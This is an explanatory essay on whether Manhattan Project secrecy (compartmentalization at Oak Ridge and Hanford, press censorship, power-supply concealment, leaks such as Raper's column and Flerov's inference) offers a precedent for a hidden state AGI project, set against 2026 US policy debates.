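# Manhattan Project secrecy as a precedent for a hidden state AGI project

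## What is being compared, and who compares it?

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army took charge of it in the summer of 1942, out of fear that Germany would get a bomb first. That September, the Army gave the command to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had been overseeing construction of the Pentagon. The first test explosion was in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and another on Nagasaki three days later.

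The project had three main sites. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, known during the war as the Clinton Engineer Works, enriched uranium by separating the rare form that splits easily, less than one percent of the natural metal, from the rest. Hanford, in Washington State, ran nuclear reactors that turned uranium into plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and assembled the weapons. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium from Oak Ridge, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium from Hanford.

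In late 1942 most of the Manhattan Project existed only on paper. At its peak in June 1944 it employed about 125,000 people, and because turnover was so high, probably around half a million took part before the war ended. Hanford's construction camp alone housed 50,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The project cost about $2 billion in the money of the time, and more than four-fifths of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford. Most of the money and people kept secret were therefore in factories rather than at Los Alamos, the site best known from films.

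*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project's cost at about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product a year, which it equates to $100 billion now. That figure fits the project's busiest year better than the whole war, when the average was nearer 0.3 percent.

### What a government would be building

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, and some writers instead discuss "superintelligence", meaning systems much smarter than any human.

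Current AI systems are models. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run produces the weights. Over weeks or months, it repeatedly passes enormous amounts of data through the model, checks the output against a target and slightly adjusts the weights.

Compute means both the computing work this takes and the chips that supply it. A data center is the building that houses the chips, along with their power supply and cooling. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city. Chessen and Martell thought in 2025 that training one model might cost as much as $100 billion by 2027.

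A data center roughly resembles Oak Ridge in that both are huge industrial plants with a small product. The products themselves are less alike. Oak Ridge made some tens of kilograms of uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and a guard could watch it leave. A training run produces a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

A state AGI project is a government-owned or government-directed effort to build AGI. It could start from nothing or take over private companies.

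### Secret how, and from whom

People often call the Manhattan Project "secret" as though that were a single fact about it. A project can hide four different things:

- **Existence.** Outsiders don't know that there is a project at all.
- **Purpose.** Outsiders can see the site, the trucks and the hiring, but not what it is all for. A government might pass off an AGI data center as ordinary cloud computing.
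- **Progress.** Outsiders know what the project is trying to make but can't tell whether success is five years off or happened last month.
- **Method.** Outsiders know that the thing works and can't reproduce it. For AI this mostly means the weights and the training techniques.

Keeping a project's existence secret also keeps its goal, results and method secret. But a government can announce a project, state its goal and boast of its results while still guarding the method.

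A state project may be kept secret from four audiences: the public, the legislature, allies and rivals. These categories are imprecise. The Soviet Union was an American ally in the war, but American security officers treated it as a rival. In a legislature, usually only a few members receive briefings.

Oak Ridge in 1944 shows why the two lists need to stay separate. Its neighbors in East Tennessee knew it existed because they could watch the Army build a town. But the vast majority of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what the project was trying to accomplish, according to the Nuclear Museum. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, remembered asking in his job interview what he would be working on and being told, "No, can't tell you. Secret! Secret, secret, secret!"

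According to a Department of Energy history, Britain had reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent its own scientists into the project's facilities. A visiting British physicist could therefore know what the plant was for while the Tennessean at the controls did not. The purpose was secret from most of the American public but not from the country's closest ally. Someone who merges the lists will wrongly conclude either that the Army hid a city or that it hid nothing.

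A project's progress should be listed separately because races depend on how far each side thinks the other has got. According to the same history, the Germans had made little progress toward a bomb, but the Allies feared otherwise until 1944, when an intelligence mission code-named Alsos investigated the German work. The Americans had a fair idea of what German physicists might be after but no reliable sense of how far they had got, and that uncertainty helped drive the American effort.

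### Who draws the comparison

Americans were calling for new Manhattan Projects long before anyone wanted one for AI. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo for Congress because some policymakers wanted a similar concentrated push in energy research. In that setting, the phrase "Manhattan Project" refers to heavy funding and urgency, not secrecy.

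The best-known AI version of the comparison is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He forecast that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He wrote that his main claim was descriptive, not normative, but he also argued at length that a government project is the only sane option, so his forecast is hard to separate from his advocacy.

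In Aschenbrenner's forecast, models improve in visible jumps until something frightens officials in Washington. A model might help a novice make a bioweapon or hack critical systems by itself, or officials might discover that China has infiltrated the American labs. He expects opinion to change very fast after that, as it did in March 2020, when within weeks the country shut down over Covid and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He finds the same pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter went to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

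He does not think the result has to be literal nationalization. It might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI labs, with the labs merging more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power.

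Judged by the four kinds of secrecy, the project Aschenbrenner proposes would be much less secret than the Manhattan Project. Congress would vote trillions for it, so both Congress and everyone who follows the news would know that it exists and roughly what it is for. He wants to keep the method, meaning the weights and the algorithms, secret from rivals, above all China. That requires harsh security around the staff but not a cover story for the building.

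In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (as quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The recommendation emphasizes speed and possession, and its publication suggests that the commission did not aim to hide the program's existence from China.

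The Energy Department has a direct link to the Manhattan Project, since its Oak Ridge National Laboratory grew out of the wartime site. On a visit there in February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The Genesis Mission, the department's program to speed up science with AI, drew the same comparison when the White House launched it that November. But the department publicizes this program, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret. The department's page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), advertises an initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform".

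Most people who call an AGI project a "Manhattan Project" mean a very large, fast effort. Aschenbrenner also means that its methods would be kept secret. In the statements quoted here, none of them proposes hiding the project's existence or purpose from the American public, the kind of secrecy that made Oak Ridge remarkable. Their silence on this would not give a worried legislator much comfort, because an official who did plan to hide a project would have no reason to publish the plan.

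### The case against the comparison

Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, object specifically to a secret AGI project. They argue that a country gains from AGI by using it widely, but people only adopt technology they trust, and they only trust it when they understand its risks and benefits. A secret military project prevents that understanding from the start. It also concentrates power in a political system that depends on spreading it out.

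To show that a technology's origins affect public trust, they cite nuclear power, which the public came to fear even though, by their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. The example supports less than they claim. They say nuclear power suffered from its association with weapons and from dread of invisible radiation, which are reasons to avoid a military project but tell us less about a secret civilian one.

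The stronger part of Chessen and Martell's case is their alternative model, the Apollo program. Apollo took a similar share of GDP to the Manhattan Project, but it was a civilian program that the government ran in public and promoted with pride. Keeping a project of that size secret is therefore a choice that needs its own justification. They add that a Manhattan framing could provoke a militarized race with China, which would depend on building power plants and data centers quickly, something China does well.

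Chessen and Martell also doubt that keeping methods secret would work. Knowledge of the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, has spread around the world, and they conclude that an attempt to lock up AGI knowledge will probably fail. Aschenbrenner disagrees because he thinks the breakthroughs most worth stealing are still there to protect. The wartime record supports Chessen and Martell less than one might expect. Scientists published the discovery of nuclear fission in open journals in early 1939, yet the Army still kept much of the later engineering secret. The dispute depends on how much of the important knowledge remains undiscovered, which can't be determined from the spread of a 2017 paper.

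Rebecca Gibbons, who approaches the question from the nuclear side, thinks nuclear weapons have become the dominant analogy for AI and that the comparison is misdirecting policy. In one of her examples, which concerns command, an American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the harm follows within the hour. The head of an AI company also makes consequential decisions more or less alone, but those decisions are about whether to release a product, and the harm comes later, through the many people who might misuse it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. This difference also matters for secrecy, because an AI company shows the world roughly what it can do every time it releases a model, whereas the bomb builders had no customers. A secret state project would have to stop releasing models or release them selectively.

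The one merit Gibbons grants the analogy is that it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous responsibility with single individuals. The three positions are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest. Chessen and Martell fear a secretive state center, while Aschenbrenner fears that a private chief executive might become able to overthrow the government. He prefers to trust the courts, the laws and the institutions that already keep the military in check.

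But those checks only work if the people responsible for them know about the project. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to be involved partly to provide checks and balances. If a government hid its AGI project from Congress, the best reason he gives for letting a government run one would no longer apply.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States has no publicly known state AGI project, but the public record can't rule one out, because a well-hidden project would leave the same record. The record does include several bodies and deals that a casual reader of headlines could mistake for such a project.

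Readers are most likely to confuse a hidden state AGI project with the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4. Trump has been trying to rename AI "super intelligence", so the name doesn't imply a machine smarter than people. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is a task force to coordinate federal policy. Clayton leads it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

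The force's outreach list runs from AI companies to religious organizations. Clayton's job includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The force is not a laboratory, and it has 120 days to report, until early 2027.

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5 to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. Attorney General Todd Blanche said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators" (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Taken at face value, his statement means that private companies will continue to build advanced AI.

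The Genesis Mission is much larger, and it does involve the government, AI companies and a great deal of compute. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The first year's awards went to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

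FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry $2.5 billion, partly in compute and access to models. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would cap Genesis work at about $468 million across three offices.

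Darío Gil, who runs the mission, spends his time giving lawmakers demonstrations and asking for more money. Congress knows what the money would buy but hasn't yet agreed to provide it, whereas Groves had to spend money without Congress knowing what it bought.

Nationalizing AI was once a thought experiment, but people now argue for and against it openly in politics. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take the companies over because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), and points out that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control.

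So far, the administration itself has been interested in owning shares. Trump said in the summer that he wanted the government to hold stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI proposed handing over 5 percent of itself, worth about $42.6 billion, according to press reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that Trump also said he had considered a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but had not raised it with the company.

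Holding a minority stake falls far short of directing research, but the precedents are worth watching. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, whose analyst Tad DeHaven says the administration acquired the holdings without congressional approval. The government's "golden share" in US Steel lets it veto some corporate decisions, which is closer to control than owning 5 percent of ordinary stock. The six companies that CBS News describes make steel, chips or magnets, or develop mineral deposits. None develops frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day.

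## How was the purpose of Oak Ridge and Hanford hidden from people who could see them?

The Army's security officers thought total secrecy unlikely in so large a project, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history. They tried to protect the scientific ideas, the industrial techniques and the military aim. In effect, they did not try to hide the existence of Oak Ridge and Hanford, only the sites' purpose, methods and progress.

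### Empty land and closed towns

The Army looked for places where few people lived. Hanford was a tiny farming community on the Columbia River, in the dry part of Washington State. The Army chose it partly for secrecy, but the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, also lists cold river water for the reactors and electricity from two new federal dams as reasons.

Safety was another reason for choosing a remote site. The planners first meant to make plutonium in Tennessee as well, but dropped the idea because Knoxville was only 15 miles from the proposed plant, according to Washington State Magazine's *Seven decades later, we consider our plutonium legacy* (2012). The Department of Energy's *Hanford Engineer Works* instead attributes the decision to Groves's view that the Tennessee site was too small. Remoteness revealed little about a site's purpose, since an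 ordinary explosives factory also needs empty land around it.

To clear the site, the Army forced out the people of two small towns, Hanford and White Bluffs, along with Wanapum Indians who fished and camped beside the river. The Council puts the number at more than 1,500, the Atomic Heritage Foundation at about 1,200. Their removal kept the people living nearest the site from seeing the details of the work, but it also gave many angry people a reason to ask what the land was for. Many landowners sued the Army over the price of their land. Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran the site, settled out of court because time mattered more to the project than money, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a short Energy Department history by F. G. Gosling.

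The Army built the town of Oak Ridge, Tennessee, behind a fence. It first planned for about 13,000 residents, but some 75,000 lived there by the end of the war, making it the fifth largest town in the state. Official maps left it out. WW2DB's *Clinton Engineer Works*, a page on an amateur history site, reports that all employees signed a declaration making them liable under the Espionage Act of 1917. The fence stopped outsiders from seeing which building did what. Because so many workers lived inside it, much of their gossip stayed among people who had signed the same declaration.

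### Telling each worker one thing

Groves called compartmentalization, the practice of giving each worker only the information needed for their own task, "the very heart of security". Under the project's regulations, employees could receive classified information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much of it as their jobs required. The regulations also divided employees into small teams, as far as possible, and barred each team from inspecting or discussing the others' work.

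These rules hid the purpose from most of the workforce. At Hanford, only a handful of workers understood it, according to the Washington Secretary of State. The rules also protected the method against spies, because an agent who got a job in one building would learn about only one step of one process.

Civilian research bodies had already used compartmentalization, mostly in laboratories, and the Army extended it to factories and suppliers. It broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that no recipient could see much of the whole. It told commercial firms not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. When the plants were ready to start, their managers had to divide orders for raw materials among several suppliers. A supplier could see that the Army wanted a great deal of something, but had little chance of working out what it was for.

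Code names hid meaning from anyone who overheard a conversation or opened a letter. Los Alamos became Site Y, and the physicist Arthur Compton became A. H. Comas. Some names were weak disguises, such as "94" for plutonium, which a chemist might have recognized in the right context as its atomic number. "Clinton Engineer Works" was better because it combined the name of the nearest town with a phrase that could describe almost any Army construction job.

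Most workers got no explanation. Security officers asked them to accept the secrecy on faith, out of patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front. At Y-12, one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, the Army gave employees a cover story, a plausible but false account of the process and the product. It warned them that it was telling them this only so that they could do their jobs. A cover story has an advantage over silence because it gives curious people an answer that can satisfy them. Without one, they make up their own. One wartime rumor held that Oak Ridge was a model socialist community set up by Eleanor Roosevelt. Security officers collected such rumors, though false ones did little to endanger the secret.

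### A shift at Y-12

A typical Y-12 operator was a young woman, quite possibly just out of high school. Only scientists had run the machines in the California laboratory where the physicist Ernest Lawrence developed the process. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Oak Ridge*, the wartime labor shortage changed that, and Y-12 employed 22,000 people at its peak.

She passed guards on her way in. Around the site, she would have seen the security staff's reminders to keep quiet on telephone stickers, handbills and slips in pay envelopes. She spent her shift at a panel, watching meters and adjusting controls to keep the readings where her instructors wanted them. She didn't visit the other plants, and the rules barred her from discussing her work with people on other teams.

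Her controls ran a calutron, a vacuum tank in a strong magnetic field that bent the paths of electrically charged uranium atoms. Atoms of the rare form, uranium-235, are slightly lighter than the rest, so they curved more tightly and landed in a separate container. She adjusted the controls to keep the beam of atoms in focus.

She could see that the building was enormous, held a lot of electrical machinery and employed thousands of people. She could reasonably conclude that the government thought the work important. But the meters in front of her didn't show what the material was, and she couldn't tell how much of it the plant had made, how much would be enough, or whether the other factories on the site were making the same thing. If she had broken the rules and described her whole day to her parents, they would have learned that she watched meters for the government, but not what the plant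 was making.

A physicist who heard the same description might have learned more, because powerful magnets and vacuum tanks would have suggested a few possible uses. The Army put high school graduates at the panels because it was short of workers, but their lack of training in physics also helped keep the purpose secret.

Work elsewhere at Oak Ridge was no more revealing. Bill Ragan, who shared a control room with 50 or 60 other men, described his job on a radio program in 1947. He said that for three years he turned a valve whenever the hand on his dial reached 100, which made it fall to zero, and then turned another valve to make it go back up.

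### Agents and editors

A separate counterintelligence force, with eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena, worked against spies, saboteurs and careless talkers. Its agents took cover jobs inside the plants and laboratories, and posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers outside them. They were mainly trying to keep foreign governments from learning the project's method and rate of progress, but Soviet spies got past them. Most of the leaks they investigated came from carelessness or ignorance.

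Groves, the Manhattan Project's director, was willing to bend security rules when they slowed the work. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist in charge of designing the bomb at Los Alamos, because he considered him essential. He did so even though an Army investigator had just reported that Oppenheimer might still have a connection to the Communist Party. The project is therefore an imperfect model of strict security.

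The press was harder to control because the Army couldn't compartmentalize newspapers. The Office of Censorship, a civilian wartime agency, ran a voluntary code, with no fines, under which editors and broadcasters agreed to avoid certain subjects. On June 28, 1943, the office's director, Byron Price, asked them to also avoid atomic energy, "atom smashing," uranium, and several other elements.

Groves and the Army's intelligence chief had hesitated for months, fearing that such a request might do more harm than good. Their fear was reasonable, because asking every newsroom in the country to say nothing about atomic energy revealed that it was a military secret. Price's list made the hint somewhat less obvious by also including obscure elements such as hafnium and ytterbium. Nathaniel Howard, Price's assistant director and a former newspaper editor, persuaded the Army that there was no other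 way to keep the project out of print.

The Army let newspapers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some local news, so long as they didn't mention the sites' purpose or connect one site with another, because the censors argued that a local paper would draw more attention by ignoring a huge land seizure and the resulting court cases than by covering them. Army representatives also visited editors. Matthias promised the papers around Hanford that they would get the story when it broke, and he later said he had kept his word on the day of the first bomb. He and his staff also spoke to local service clubs to calm rumors about DuPont, the chemical company building the plant.

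The project's own security staff read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines to see how well the voluntary system was working. Several papers printed things they shouldn't have. But conditions favored the system, because the country was at war, most editors wanted to help, and they could expect the secrecy to end with the fighting.

### Factories that gave little away

Nobody could recognize a uranium enrichment plant as they would a steel mill, by seeing what went in and what came out, because no enrichment plant had ever existed at that scale. Uranium-235 is hard to separate because it is rare and chemically identical to the rest of the metal. Gosling (1999) notes that in 1940 a single laboratory instrument would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. At that rate, producing a kilogram in a year would have taken 27 million instruments. An outsider who knew the physics of 1940 had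 good reason to think that nobody would try to separate uranium-235 in quantity.

The Army tried several methods at once, which made the site's purpose even harder to guess. K-25, then the largest building in the world, pushed uranium gas through more than 3,000 stages of fine barriers, which the lighter atoms passed through slightly more easily. A third plant, S-50, used 2,142 columns, each 48 feet high. The plants looked very different from the outside, so a visitor would have had no obvious reason to think that all three did the same job.

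Oak Ridge also produced very little for its size. Railroad cars arrived full and left empty. George Turner, who managed workers there, recalled on the 1947 program that one man had watched two smokestacks, which were actually air intakes, every day for two months without seeing any smoke. The man decided that something funny was going on and said he was leaving. He was right that the plant didn't behave like a factory, but this gave him more reason to suspect waste or fraud than a weapon.

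Other war plants made Oak Ridge and Hanford less conspicuous without any effort by the Army. A big guarded site with a vague name was strange in 1939, but there were plenty of them by 1943. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that supplied Oak Ridge with electricity, also supplied a bomber factory in Nashville and the world's largest aluminum plant, south of Knoxville, according to TVA's *Powering World War II*. In the Northwest, growing shipyards and airplane plants drew power from the same federal network as Hanford, according to the Bonneville Power Administration's *Corridors of Power*.

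### How much power did the sites use?

Electricity looks like the weak point in this kind of secrecy, because a plant can't run without it and the supplier has to measure it. Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who managed the project under Groves, wrongly wrote in his 1987 autobiography that Oak Ridge had been using one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. *The Manhattan Project* repeats the error, which is large enough to matter here.

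*Kilowatts to Kilotons* (Reed, 2015) puts Oak Ridge's real share of the country's electricity generation at about 0.9 percent in August 1945, its month of highest sustained use. All the facilities there together consumed about 200 million kilowatt-hours that month, an average draw of about 269 megawatts. The country was then generating about 272.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 22.7 billion a month.

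TVA's output also rules out Nichols's claim. One-seventh of national generation would have been about 39 billion kilowatt-hours a year, but TVA generated only 12 billion in 1945 for all its customers.

Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of TVA's capacity. The power lines into Oak Ridge could carry up to 310 megawatts, about one-eighth of the 2,507 megawatts TVA could generate by August 1945. The guess looks even better with TVA's own figure of 2,200 megawatts for the growth of its system by 1945, which puts Oak Ridge's share at 14 percent, almost exactly one-seventh. This doesn't prove what Nichols had in mind, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

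Hanford needed a very reliable supply of electricity, which it drew from the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams through the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that ran the region's transmission lines. On March 10, 1945, one of the bomb-carrying balloons that Japan released across the Pacific hit a line between the two dams, and the resulting surge briefly shut down all three of Hanford's reactors.

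### Why the power draw didn't expose the project

The secrecy is less surprising given the corrected figure, because Oak Ridge used less than one percent of the nation's electricity and didn't stand out in national totals. If it had used a seventh, it would have disrupted supply far beyond Tennessee, and power companies all over the country would have wanted to know why.

Oak Ridge's electricity use stood out regionally, so the secret depended on who could see the regional accounts and how they interpreted them. TVA's staff knew that a very large customer had arrived near Clinton, but according to the agency, even its chairman didn't know what the power was for until the bombs fell. Outsiders had less information. The government's wartime manual, reproduced in ibiblio's *Tennessee Valley Authority*, listed TVA's generating capacity to the kilowatt but described the demand only as "several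 types of war production".

About three-quarters of TVA's output in fiscal 1945 went to war industries. A German analyst who obtained that total would still have had to separate Oak Ridge's share from the rest. The analyst could easily have attributed almost any amount of power to aluminum smelters, because they use enormous amounts of electricity and everyone knew that the Army wanted airplanes. Oak Ridge also had its own power plant, which a study of TVA's sales would have missed.

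The engineers who planned Hanford's power supply in the Northwest knew how much power the plant needed and roughly how big it was, but none of them seemed to know what it would make. Hoard and Curtin (1946), in *Power system development for service to Hanford plutonium plant*, recall that their colleagues at the Bonneville Power Administration first heard of Hanford early in 1943 as a "mystery load". The engineers had orders not to discuss the location, the amount of power, the routes of the lines or even the need for reliability unless they had to. An Oregon congressman publicly linked the mystery load to a new weapon in April 1944, but he didn't mention atomic energy.

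### What the secrecy cost the work

The scientists complained the loudest about compartmentalization. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped write Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, told a congressional committee after the war that it had kept people from seeing that they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs, and that "we could have had it eighteen months earlier."

Szilard's estimate of the delay cannot be tested, and it may not count against the Army. A civilian research committee had required strict compartmentalization since June 1940. Construction of Y-12 began in February 1943, so the people in charge must have put the facts together by then. If Szilard was right, much of the delay would have arisen before Groves took command.

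Other losses certainly happened under Groves. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month because he found the policy so depressing, and said it was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on rules for exchanging information between Los Alamos and the Chicago reactor laboratory. The rules named who could talk to each other and excluded some subjects, including the timetable. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules were too tight, and Oppenheimer soon found the channels between laboratories inadequate. British visitors in late 1942 thought the policy was already too strict for efficient work, but they had a grievance, since the Americans were also using the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them.

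Groves thought that compartmentalization sped up the work by keeping scientists out of one another's problems and making them "stick to their knitting". That may well have been true of some of them, but he was defending his own policy. James Franck, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, is a better witness because he conceded something to each side. In September 1945 he said that the Army had been unrelenting about secrecy and had needed to be, but that the secrecy had wasted the country's talent and time, though he didn't estimate how much time.

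Secrecy also made engineers' work harder. Hoard and Curtin wrote that they sometimes despaired of getting enough technical information about Hanford's equipment to design the best power system for it. They had to guarantee an extremely reliable power supply to machines they weren't allowed to understand. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1982), blueprints at Hanford were usually classified, so supervisors had to relay the specifications to the workers.

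Workers at Oak Ridge were bored and never saw a result they could take pride in, and some thought they were wasting their time. The town's recreation association responded with a large program of leisure activities, including ten softball leagues with 81 teams.

The secrecy extended to the hazards of the work. Mary Anne Bufard, who worked in an Oak Ridge laundry, held clean uniforms up to an instrument and sent them back for another wash if it clicked. She learned only after the bombing of Hiroshima that she had been checking for radiation. Her instructions were good enough for routine cases, but a worker who doesn't know what the clicks mean is badly placed to notice when the routine isn't enough, or to decide how carefully to protect her own hands.

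## Who found out before Hiroshima, and from what clues?

Before Hiroshima, most Americans did not know about the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet government did, even though keeping the bomb secret from the Soviets had been one of Groves's aims. On August 9, 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, the *New York Times* reported that the director of the Office of Censorship had called the project the "best-kept single secret of the war", according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. The Army made the same claim in its own publicity.

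### What the Army counted as a leak

The Army's own investigators had little reason to think the project was perfectly secret. From September 1943, they looked into more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information, according to the project's official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. The history also lists about 100 suspected espionage cases and about 200 suspected sabotage cases.

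A leak here means any case in which classified information about the project reached someone unauthorized to have it. Most seem to have been accidents. An employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand, a reminder that the Espionage Act might apply, and a warning not to do it again.

Some investigations led to sources outside the project. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, which they contrasted with the infinitely greater power of God. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless. The popular press had written plenty about fission before the war, so a preacher could have learned about it without a leak from Oak Ridge.

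The 1,500 cases amount to about one for every 330 of the roughly half a million people who passed through the project, which seems low for a workforce with such high turnover. Investigators could count only the leaks they noticed, so the figure depends on how hard they looked as well as how much people talked. They investigated a pamphlet about God but did not catch the most damaging spy at Los Alamos.

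### "Uncle Sam's Mystery Town"

On March 13, 1944, the *Cleveland Press* ran "Forbidden City," an article by its columnist John Raper, who had just vacationed in New Mexico. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) reprints it in full in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* and ranks it as the worst press violation of the project's secrecy.

Raper describes the approach to Los Alamos as a visitor might have described it to him, and doesn't claim to have been inside. A man on a motorcycle appears in the driver's mirror, three soldiers with rifles surround the car at the gate, and two jeeps escort it to an office and out again. Behind the fence are laboratories, schools, a hospital, a dance hall, a jail, and 5,000 to 6,000 people.

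He got a lot right. He named Los Alamos and knew that a private boys' school had stood there. He identified Oppenheimer as its "Mr. Big" and listed his degrees and university posts. He had heard that mechanics were never allowed to finish a piece of work and had to pass it on half made, a slightly exaggerated account of compartmentalization. He also passed on reports of "tremendous explosions", which may have come from experiments on implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives. Those experiments had begun the previous summer.

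He put Los Alamos 53 miles almost due east of Santa Fe, when it is 35 miles to the northwest. He also thought that hardly anyone could leave and that all the residents had to stay until six months after the war, though many of them went into Santa Fe to shop.

Raper could offer only local guesses about the purpose of Los Alamos. Thousands of people believed that Oppenheimer was developing chemical weapons, and others thought the work was on new explosives. The guess Raper found most interesting was a beam that would stop the engines of German planes in flight. Drivers near Los Alamos had supposedly seen their engines and radios die together and start again 15 or 20 minutes later. None of the informants Raper asked had heard this from the drivers themselves.

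An ordinary reader in Cleveland would therefore have learned that the laboratory existed and who ran it, but not what it was for. A physicist could have inferred more, because a theoretical physicist would be an unlikely choice to run a poison gas factory. *Time* planned a follow-up about atom smashing on the West Coast, which suggests that somebody at the magazine had started from Oppenheimer's career and ignored the talk of a death ray.

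The Office of Censorship stopped the *Time* story, and Groves kept other papers from picking up Raper's. He had Raper investigated and interviewed. The voluntary press code carried no penalties, so Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific. He dropped the idea when he learned that the columnist was in his sixties.

Colonel Whitney Ashbridge, who commanded the post at Los Alamos, wrote to Groves about the article five days after it appeared. He was angry with the newspaper, but he also passed on his security chief's opinion that nobody could have prevented the leak. Thousands of local construction workers had been on the site, and Raper had probably combined town gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. The director of the boys' school had told Ashbridge that everyone in Santa Fe knew about some scientific project. They had been curious for several months but learned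 nothing more and lost interest, which probably protected Los Alamos better than anything Groves did to Raper.

People in Washington knew more than people in Santa Fe. Wellerstein, quoted by History News Network, says that shortly before the bomb was used, it was "something of an 'open secret'" in Washington that the Army was working on a new weapon involving atomic energy. These insiders knew the project's purpose, which Raper never learned. But "open secret" is a loose phrase, and we can't tell from it how many people knew or how much they believed. Wartime Washington was full of talk about secret weapons, and people who heard that the Army wanted an atomic bomb didn't necessarily know that it would have one that summer.

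### The missing papers

The most famous outsider to find out was Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist in his late twenties. In 1940 he and a colleague, Konstantin Petrzhak, had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without anything hitting them, and they reported it in the American journal *Physical Review*. The paper should have interested hundreds of nuclear physicists, but it went almost unnoticed, according to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books. Flerov therefore had a personal reason to look for replies.

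After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, he went into the military and trained to service aircraft. He kept trying to follow uranium research in his spare time, and noticed that the foreign articles had disappeared. His conclusion, spelled out with the steps it needs, runs roughly like this:

1. Foreign journals had printed papers on fission regularly before the war, and now they printed none.
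2. The subject had not run dry. Physicists had only just learned that a chain reaction might be possible, and the open questions were good enough to make a career.
3. The war had moved many physicists to other work, such as radar. That would thin out a busy field, but it would hardly empty it.
4. Somebody was therefore holding papers back, and the likeliest reason to hold back papers on uranium was a bomb.

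He was right about the cause, as American physicists were voluntarily withholding their papers. In March 1946 John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, finally forwarded a batch of them for publication. APS News (2024) prints his letter to Edward Condon, the physicist who had left Los Alamos in disgust at its secrecy. Tate was still worried that people might criticize him for printing the papers.

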